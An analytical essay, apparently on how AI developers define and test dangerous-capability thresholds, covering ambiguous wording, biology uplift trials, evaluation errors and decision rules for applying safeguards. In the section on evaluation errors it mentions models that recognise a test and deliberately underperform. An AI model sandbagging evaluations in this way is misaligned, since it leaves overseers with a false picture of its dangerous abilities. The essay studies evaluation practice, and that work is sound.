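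OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI stated that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical, and that Astra had played no part in the break-in. It did not explain which clause the Hugging Face models had failed to meet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had already said that if the incident didn't cross the line, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

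OpenAI may have had a good answer. But halting development is expensive, so a company that has promised to do it has a financial reason to prefer the narrow reading. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the company chose that reading because of the evidence or to save money.

The same incident reopened an older argument over the phrase "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's table. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, when a model with High cyber ability is in large-scale internal use. In the next column, OpenAI describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. In February 2026, critics said that OpenAI had skipped these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models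 that also had long-range autonomy, which it said this one had not shown.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the 2025 text was new, noted that the text did not make clear whether the misalignment safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI could have fixed this ambiguity with one sentence before it affected any model. By July, Johnson was arguing that models able to operate for days plainly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards were required on either reading.

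### Help with chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which could describe both a software engineer and a microbiologist who has spent three years growing bacteria. A model that gives the microbiologist the last piece of help she needs might still leave the engineer unable to make a weapon. OpenAI's version specifies a basic *relevant* background, which excludes the engineer more clearly but leaves open whether a chemist who has never handled living cells would qualify.

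"Significantly" is harder to apply. Suppose a perfect study found that a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. That sounds significant when described as a fivefold increase, but negligible when described as four extra successes in 10,000. More data would not settle which description matters.

The help may also be very uneven, in that a model could turn one novice in a thousand into a competent weapon-maker and do nothing for the rest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this problem about OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 100,000 people with bad intentions tried, 0.01% of them would be ten people, which is enough to be dangerous. If only twenty tried, probably none would succeed. A developer could say which percentage it meant if it had derived its threshold from a stated risk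 tolerance and an estimate of the number of attempts, but it has no obvious way to choose if it began with the word "significantly".

Anthropic's threshold also refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. This could mean that a model must help with every stage, or only with the stage that would otherwise have stopped them. The difference matters for a model that gives excellent advice on growing an agent but poor advice on spreading it. The second reading fits the threshold's purpose better, since an attacker who already knows how to spread an agent needs no help with that.

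The weapons must also have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Few chemical weapons could cause harm on that scale. Applying those examples strictly would exclude most chemical weapons from a threshold that explicitly names them, so Anthropic presumably means something milder here.

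Anthropic has tightened this sort of language for one threshold. In February 2026, its threshold for novel weapons also depended on "significantly" helping users. At the time, Anthropic gave moderately resourced teams with expert backing as an example of those users, and described the harm as far beyond that of COVID-19. In May it switched to a test of substitution, under which a model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and puts the number of specialists in the hundreds.

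The new test is an improvement because an assessor can ask specialists what they contribute and check whether the model supplies it. Anthropic also lowered the level of harm required, from far worse than COVID-19 to about as bad as COVID-19 or worse. But the phrase "functionally substitute" is still imprecise. A human specialist notices when a colleague has misread a result, and it isn't obvious whether a model that knows as much but never notices such mistakes would count as a substitute.

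### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that could speed up research so much that dangerous abilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. The company's tests for this currently focus on AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier form of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

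The threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect later that month, was still ambiguous even though it specified a number and a period. A model would cross it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of progress.

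Productivity and progress thresholds are very different tests, because progress also depends on computing power and time for experiments to run. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait a week for results. METR spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model in the autumn rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Scores on a benchmark index had meanwhile been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The productivity figure came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own speed. But even if the employees overestimated their productivity several times over, Anthropic would have comfortably passed a productivity threshold while remaining close to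 the edge of a progress threshold.

By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had added a footnote to explain what doubling means. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use 3 times as much computing power for training, and better methods make each unit of it 3 times as effective. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one:

ordinary year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

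year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

Progress of this kind multiplies from year to year, so an 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 times the ordinary 9-fold rate (log 18 ÷ log 9). Someone who took "double" to mean 18-fold, because 18 is twice 9, would declare the threshold crossed far too early.

Version 3.4 gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, rather than, say, more staff or computing power, so that progress seems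 likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

The double comparison deals with a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose progress without AI used to be 9-fold a year but, now that the easy ideas have run out, would be only 3-fold. AI tools double that pace, so a year brings two 3-fold gains, which restores the old 9-fold rate. Anthropic decided that this doubling would not count. It reasons that if AI has only been making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the two may go on cancelling out, whereas the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement.

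The exclusion makes sense for a threshold about speed, since overseers have as much time as before. But it means two equally capable models could fall on different sides of the threshold because good ideas were scarcer in one year than in another. It also leaves out a company whose progress would halve if it switched its AI off. Depending that heavily on AI for research may be dangerous even at a steady pace if the AI is untrustworthy. That risk may fit better under Anthropic's separate threshold for AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage.

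Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and by the autumn even the July wording left much to interpretation. METR estimated progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below double. More data might reduce that uncertainty, but some of the disagreement was about words. METR compared progress with the period before October 2025, and somebody has to decide whether AI's contribution to research was already "significant" by then. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that Anthropic had already passed the line for dramatic acceleration.

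*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. On 9 November, Anthropic stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In a stock-market filing the next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The July version of the threshold allows for this because it covers progress that Anthropic observes "or expects". The February version referred to what "a model could" do, and under that wording the filing would have been much harder to reconcile with the assessment of Mythos 5.2.

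OpenAI uses a different number for a similar danger. In its framework, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3, made in about four weeks. The one-fifth figure is exact, but "several months" is not, and what counts as a generation depends largely on what a company chooses to release under a new name.

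### How precise a threshold should be

A precise threshold lets people plan. Engineers can see how close the next model is and start building safeguards, and a rival or a government can predict when the developer will slow down. Precision also lets outsiders catch a breach. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round three days late. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", nobody could have detected a three-day lapse. A number fixed in advance is also harder to reinterpret when a launch is due. If the limit is "many" systems, an executive who wants to release a model can persuade himself that twelve doesn't reach it, which he can't do if the limit is ten.

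Teams kept almost exactly to the three-month rule, but Anthropic found that it pushed them to test often when they should have been testing thoroughly. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months.

Numbers tied to particular tests go out of date faster. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the tests written into its policy with a requirement for a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them in advance, and a fixed test could miss a new danger or be much stricter than the danger warranted. Staff had already swapped the autonomy tasks named in the policy for ones they thought were better, and Anthropic later listed this swap among the cases where it might have broken the letter of its own rules.

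A developer can also train a model, deliberately or not, until it scores just on the right side of a numerical threshold. The score may also measure the wrong thing. Most test scores can rank models, but a five-point gain may reflect a small improvement in ability at one end of the scale and a huge one at the other, so there is seldom a natural place to draw the line.

xAI's framework of August 2025 shows the attractions and the drawbacks of numerical cut-offs. xAI set itself the condition that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about dangerous subjects. For loss of control, it required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. Anybody with the results can check such limits. But the first measures how often a model refuses, and a very dangerous model with good manners would pass. If each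 attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, somebody who rephrased a question twenty times would get an answer about 64% of the time. The second limit would accept a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases, and the test says little about whether the model could escape control if it tried.

Google DeepMind and Meta define their thresholds by describing the harm a model could enable. In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model crossed the threshold if it would give weapon-makers with low to moderate resources enough help to add expected harm on a "severe" scale. In Meta's framework of February 2025, a model crossed it if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios. Both descriptions refer to the harm itself, so they will still apply if the tests change, but an outsider can't tell from them where the threshold lies. Under Meta's wording,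 if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, each could say that its own did not *uniquely* enable anything.

Descriptions can also miss dangerous models. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks only if it automates operations or the discovery of flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a model might make human hackers vastly more effective long before it automates their work. Because "automating" is one of the clearer words in OpenAI's framework, such a model would clearly fall below the threshold despite being dangerous.

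OpenAI has proposed shared industry limits based partly on perplexity. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, it accepts that applying the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Perplexity gives an exact figure, but an exact threshold does little for accountability if only the company can take the measurement. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

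In biology, a precise threshold can also be dangerous to publish. The most useful one would list the exact steps at which attackers fail and specify which of them a model must not help with, but that list could help attackers. Developers therefore publish a general description and keep the sensitive detail within a smaller group. Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and share them with policymakers, but not to publish them. It may also redact parts of its Risk Reports for public safety, although at least 200 employees must see the full text and Anthropic must disclose that it made the redactions. This secrecy is reasonable, but it means the public has to judge a biological threshold by its general description.

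A developer can get much of the benefit of precision without relying on a single number. It can define the threshold in words, by the harm, and use test scores to trigger a mandatory closer look. It can also publish a few hypothetical cases beforehand, such as a model that breaks into five well-defended companies through the same flaw, and say whether each would cross the threshold. Courts make words like "reasonable" workable in a similar way, because each ruling narrows what can be argued in the next case. Anthropic already assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation" to a named officer. If that officer published the reasoning behind each call, readers could later hold the company to it. OpenAI could do the same by explaining, clause by clause, why it classed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

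## What tests can show about a model near the line

Once a developer has decided what its threshold means, it must find out what its model can do. The evidence usually comes in stages, from automated tests to studies that last months. Anthropic described most of these stages for biological weapons in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report it published with the model in May 2025.

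### How developers gather evidence

Automated tests come first because they are cheap to run. Some are exam questions about virology or laboratory methods. Others give the model search tools, biology software and a long, multi-step task. The developer chooses a score that would concern it. For one set of virology questions, Anthropic used 22.1%, the average score of human experts. For two longer virology tasks, it set two cutoffs, at 50% and 80%. A score below 50% would help rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold, a score above 80% would suggest that it had, and a score in between would call for more evidence. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

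Experts then question the model at length. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days with Opus 4, using versions with and without safeguards, to see how far it could help with the hardest parts of a weapons project. They assessed in a written report, without giving a score, whether releasing the model without stronger protection would meaningfully raise the risk. They found substantially more risk in certain parts of the process, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

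Experts can notice dangers that no test question covers, but there are few of them and their verdicts are hard to check. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare specialists needed for novel weapons. It may have relied on fewer than ten experts to reach that conclusion, according to an outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological (CB) risk, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. Only three of those experts judged the model's help with chemical weapons.

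A controlled uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. It measures uplift instead of inferring it from the model's knowledge, so it comes closer to what most biological thresholds describe. Such trials are expensive and rare. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, credited only Anthropic with reporting one.

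Real use can also provide evidence, such as incidents, reports of misuse and suspicious patterns in the logs. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for these, but one that has released the weights mostly can't. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should therefore keep monitoring where they can and test especially hard before publishing weights.

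An incident can settle a question that tests left open, since a model that has broken into a well-defended company can evidently do so. But the absence of incidents is only weak evidence that a model is safe. In the invented example from earlier, terrorists make 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, so the chance of a year with no successful attack is 98%. If a model doubled each attempt's chance of success, that figure would still be 96%. It could take decades for a developer to notice the difference.

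### Why a pass proves little

Anthropic calls most of its tests "rule-out" evaluations. If a model fails one, the developer can conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. Passing doesn't show that the model has the ability, because the tests mostly cover things that are necessary for it but not sufficient. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses won't guide a novice through the work, but one that answers them all may still give bad advice when an experiment fails for no obvious reason.

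Some invented numbers show how lopsided this is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is over the threshold. Models over the threshold pass its quick test 95% of the time, and models below the threshold pass it 60% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the model is over the threshold once the result is in:

after a fail: (0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 3%

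after a pass: (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 28%

Failing the test cuts the chance that the model has crossed the threshold to about a seventh of what it was, while passing raises it by less than half. If models below the threshold improve until 95% of them pass as well, a pass leaves the chance at its original 20%. Running ten such tests doesn't help much if all ten measure book knowledge, because a model that passes one will probably pass the rest.

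Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology arose once its models were passing most of the quick tests. Anthropic blamed the science of model evaluation, which it said "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". It needed tests that harmless models would fail, because more quick tests of the same kind would not have resolved the ambiguity.

Anthropic uses the term "rule-in" evaluations for tests meant to confirm that a model has crossed a capability threshold. They set a higher bar than rule-out tests because they require consistent, reliable performance, and they usually involve an uplift trial, which makes them much harder to run. Anthropic ran mostly rule-out tests on Opus 4. It ruled out the higher of its two biological thresholds at the time, which concerned help for state programmes, but could not rule out the lower one, which concerned help for people with basic technical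 training.

The doubt has since shifted to novel weapons. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with novel ones. The tests for novel weapons are one-sided in the same way. One early test asked unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. Anthropic thought a model that did badly would be unlikely to help invent a weapon, but it couldn't say what score should count as a pass. Its previous model had already beaten the roughly 10% that the test's makers expected from human experts. Anthropic therefore took the result only as weak evidence, and worried that a series of small gains could make it hard to notice when a model crossed an important line.

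### Anthropic's two-day planning trial

For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic hired outside participants, split them into groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scoring guide.

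| Group | Average score | Uplift over control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70-fold |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53-fold |

Anthropic's threat analysis found that an uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5-fold or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53-fold, but Anthropic decided that this was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did clear Sonnet 4, a smaller model.

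The caution was reasonable, because results from groups this small can't distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. If each group had nine people and the ± figures describe the spread among individual participants, the 95% range for Opus 4's uplift is roughly 1.8-fold to 3.6-fold. Any other reading of the ± figures makes the averages less precise and the range wider.

No model could have reached the upper cut-off in this trial, the level that Anthropic associated with significant risk. The control group averaged 25%, so even a group with perfect plans would have shown only a 4-fold uplift, which is below the cut-off. Anthropic also gave an alternative form of the cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the difference between the two average scores, it was also out of reach, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. In practice, the trial could only clear a model or leave it in doubt, much like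 the quick tests.

A score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success, since every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world success, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill, but kept similar cut-offs as a precaution. It used a probabilistic model to translate uplift in the trials into real-world uplift, and said it was unsure how well the two correspond.

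### An eight-week trial in a laboratory

A written plan can't show whether its author could carry it out. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether people could do the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest public one of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave each of them four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

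The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is well within what chance would produce. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but even that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

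So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled evidence from all five tasks in a further analysis. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An analysis devised afterwards deserves less trust than one fixed in advance, though several versions of this one gave broadly similar overall estimates. They also split the tasks into 22 steps and found that people with models got further at 21 of them.

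In the invented example, a developer could release a model if its uplift was below 1.1-fold, needed safeguards if it was between 1.1-fold and 2-fold, and had to wait if it was higher. Even if uplift on one task accurately measured uplift on a whole attack, the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes values in all three ranges, so the developer would need a rule for acting on an interval. The result is more useful against extreme claims, because it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled a novice's chances at a typical laboratory task.

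Novices improved far more on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which is somewhat larger than the ratio of the accuracies. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

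Both trials used models of about the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models. Knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. The novices in the laboratory often asked for the wrong materials because a model had recommended them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

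### Why the results arrive late

Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work for their trial on 22 August 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before, so they had little time to use either. By publication, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5.

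Researchers can't speed this up much, because cells take time to grow and novices take time to learn. A shorter or smaller trial would be even less likely to detect an effect. By the standard formula used earlier, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to detect a doubling from a success rate of 6.6%, and about 1,500 in each group to detect a 1.42-fold rise.

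Even a short trial can produce outdated results. In Anthropic's two-day planning trial, the participants who used Sonnet 4 had an early version that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released.

The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial finds a large uplift from an old model, a stronger successor will presumably provide at least as much. But if the uplift is small, the successor may still provide a large one, and users may also have become better at getting help from models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

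### Errors and the direction in which they push

A developer can allow for an error more easily if it knows whether the error makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The main sources push in different directions:

| Source of error | Usual effect on the evidence | Mistake it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete elicitation | Model looks weaker than it is | Miss |
| Model recognises the test and holds back | Model looks weaker than it is | Miss |
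| Saturated test | Nearly every model passes | False alarm |
| Contaminated test | Model looks stronger than it is | False alarm |
| Test easier than the real task | Model looks more useful to an attacker than it is | False alarm |
| Test leaves out skilled or patient attackers | Model looks less useful to an attacker than it is | Miss |

Incomplete elicitation is the most awkward of these problems for a safety decision. A quick test is informative mainly when the model fails, but a model can fail because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a developer's measurement as a lower bound on what others might get out of the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which, on some tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

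The best recent estimate of one part of this error comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model's scores improve when testers let it work for longer. The researchers gave models far more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than usual, let them submit repeated answers and compared the scores with those at typical token budgets.

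The gain depended heavily on the test. On research-level mathematics problems, a budget ten times larger added about 12 percentage points, averaged over six models. A very large budget increase also added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields. On two programming tests and a medical one, the gain was about one point or less. The mathematics gain varied widely between models and was measured on only 12 problems, so adding 12 points to every score would be a poor correction.

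McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still solving more hacking challenges when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the tests did not show the most these models could do. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets. A developer that tests every generation with the same small budget may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

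Other work suggests that more reasoning or a larger token budget doesn't always improve a model's score. *Claw-Eval* (2026) varied how much two models could reason before acting. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points between the lowest setting and the highest, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stayed within 3.7 points of each other. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a simulation of larger token budgets showed almost no improvement on hacking tasks, even though one model had hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. A developer therefore has to test a larger budget to learn whether it would help.

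In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, which involved designing genetic sequences, the model had one million tokens and two hours of tool use, while the humans it competed with had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes this limit, estimating that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and suggests that Anthropic show how the model's score changes as its budget grows. It still agrees that the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

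How much elicitation is realistic depends partly on whether an attacker can tell good answers from bad ones. On Anthropic's questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic used the lower figure because an attacker who received 30 answers wouldn't know which was right. That argument is weaker for hacking, where an attacker can often try an exploit and see whether it works. McFadyen and colleagues found that on Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they didn't.

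People also fail to get the most out of a model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models scored 25% on one molecular biology test, while the best model working alone scored 49%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. Better training might therefore have produced a larger uplift. But participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough.

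Models can also deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, which would make a dangerous model look safe.

A test is saturated when models pass it so easily that their scores no longer help to tell them apart. The virology questions on which experts averaged 22.1% were saturated before Opus 4, because the previous model had also beaten the experts. A developer that relies on saturated tests can't clear harmless models and may not notice how much stronger each new model is, so it has to turn to softer evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by early 2026, and the company's finding on Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

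Contamination means a model can find or remember the answers instead of working them out. Anthropic found this in several computational biology tasks meant to test whether a model could analyse new pathogens. Models sometimes got very high scores by searching published papers or recalling their training data. Contamination makes a high score less alarming, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a low one, because a model that fails even when it could look up or recall the answers has probably not mastered the skill. Anthropic's models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of the six tasks, and those four results are still reassuring.

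In an uplift trial, leaked answers can reduce the measured uplift, because they help the control group too. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial found test questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early on one test. In a separate virology task, they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Novices without models then scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, so the task showed no uplift.

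The gap between test tasks and real harm is the hardest error to estimate. Tests can overstate the risk when they make the work easier than it would be in a real attack. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, whereas an attacker would have to find the equipment and materials and then join every step together. But an attacker might also have more time than the study's eight weeks, or some training in biology, which would help them notice when a model is wrong. In those cases, the tests would understate the risk.

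Much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Most of the experts Anthropic surveyed considered it important, but some thought its importance as a barrier may be overstated. The laboratory trial gave some support to the second view, because growing cells supposedly takes a lot of tacit knowledge and more than half of the novices without a model managed it. If tacit knowledge is also less of a barrier in the other steps, the 2.53-fold uplift in Anthropic's planning trial may be a better guide to the danger than the 1.42-fold uplift in the laboratory.

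## Deciding when crossing is uncertain, and how wide a margin to keep

After months of testing, a developer may still know only that its model has, say, a 10% chance of being over a capability threshold. It has to decide whether to apply the stronger safeguards, and either choice could be wrong. Decision theory has a simple rule that uses how bad each mistake would be to set the probability above which the developer should apply them.

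### What each mistake costs

Suppose p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A false alarm costs F, which is everything the developer and its users lose when safeguards go onto a model that didn't need them. A miss costs M, which is how much worse things go, on average, when a model over the threshold lacks the safeguards than when it has them. A developer that applies the safeguards faces an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and one that leaves them off faces p × M. Applying them is the cheaper choice when:

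p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and the developer should go with whichever answer is more likely.

The invented example from earlier shows how such a ratio might arise. (The calculations from here on are the author's own.) With 20 attempts a year, a model right at the 2-fold threshold adds 200 expected deaths a year, and safeguards that stop 90% of the added risk prevent 180 of them. If the developer counts each death as a loss of $10 million, the safeguards prevent $1.8 billion of harm a year. Suppose they cost $90 million a year in staff, computing and lost business, whether or not the model is dangerous. Then F is $90 million and M is $1.8 billion minus $90 million, or $1.71 billion. M is 19 times F,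 so the developer should apply the safeguards once the chance of crossing exceeds 5%.

M includes only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, so a developer with weak safeguards has a smaller M and a higher cut-off. This makes sense, though it looks perverse, because a useless filter doesn't make a dangerous model safer. That developer should compare release with delay, which has its own F and M.

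The value of further testing can be estimated from the same figures. At a 5% chance of crossing, a developer that applies the safeguards expects to waste 95% of $90 million, or about $86 million a year, so a perfect, instant test would be worth up to that much. At a 0.5% chance, it would leave the safeguards off and expect to lose 0.5% of $1.71 billion, or about $9 million, so the same test would be worth about a tenth as much. Testing is most valuable for models near the cut-off. Real tests take time, and until the results arrive the developer has to act on its current estimate of the probability.

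The rule simplifies by treating every miss as equally bad. Two models might each have a 5% chance of exceeding a 2-fold uplift, but if the worst case is 2.1-fold for one and 10-fold for the other, the second deserves more caution. A fuller calculation would multiply the harm at each possible level of uplift by the probability of that level, although few developers could estimate those harms and probabilities.

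### "Cannot rule out" as a number

Under a precautionary trigger, safeguards apply as soon as the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. This rule also depends on a probability cut-off, but leaves it unstated. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" sets the cut-off at zero. No set of tests can bring a probability to exactly zero, so even a spelling checker would need the safeguards. Anyone who uses the phrase must therefore have a higher cut-off in mind, even if they have never worked it out.

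Each possible number implies a view about how bad a miss is:

| "Cannot rule out" means a chance above | Implied cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | Equal |
| 20% | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 times |
| 1% | 99 times |
| 0.1% | 999 times |

Working backwards like this can expose a position that is hard to defend. One of the two officials described earlier would release a model with a one-in-five chance of being over a biological weapons threshold. If the safeguards work, that official is treating a miss as no more than four times as bad as some unnecessary filtering.

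Developers' policies do not specify how low the probability of crossing a threshold must be. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, or else act as though the model had passed it. In ordinary speech, "unlikely" can describe a chance of 25% or of 1%. In a footnote, Anthropic predicts that there may be a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it cannot rule out the risk "to our satisfaction".

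Anthropic's two-day planning trial allows a rough guess at its cut-off, the probability of crossing above which it won't clear a model. The company cleared Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70-fold, but not Opus 4, with 2.53-fold, when the limit for acceptable risk was 2.8-fold. If each group had nine people, the ± figures describe the spread among individuals, and the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true uplift exceeded 2.8-fold was about 0.5% for Sonnet 4 and 29% for Opus 4. If the trial had been Anthropic's only evidence, its cut-off would have been somewhere between those figures. A cut-off of 0.5% makes sense if a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm, and one of 29% if it is little more than twice as bad.

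Testing laboratories are often more explicit about how much risk of a wrong decision they accept. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the body that accredits them in Britain, gives worked examples in which a laboratory accepts an item only if the probability of accepting it wrongly is at or below a stated maximum. An AI developer couldn't calculate such a probability nearly as well as a laboratory that weighs metal parts, but it could still publish the maximum it was aiming for.

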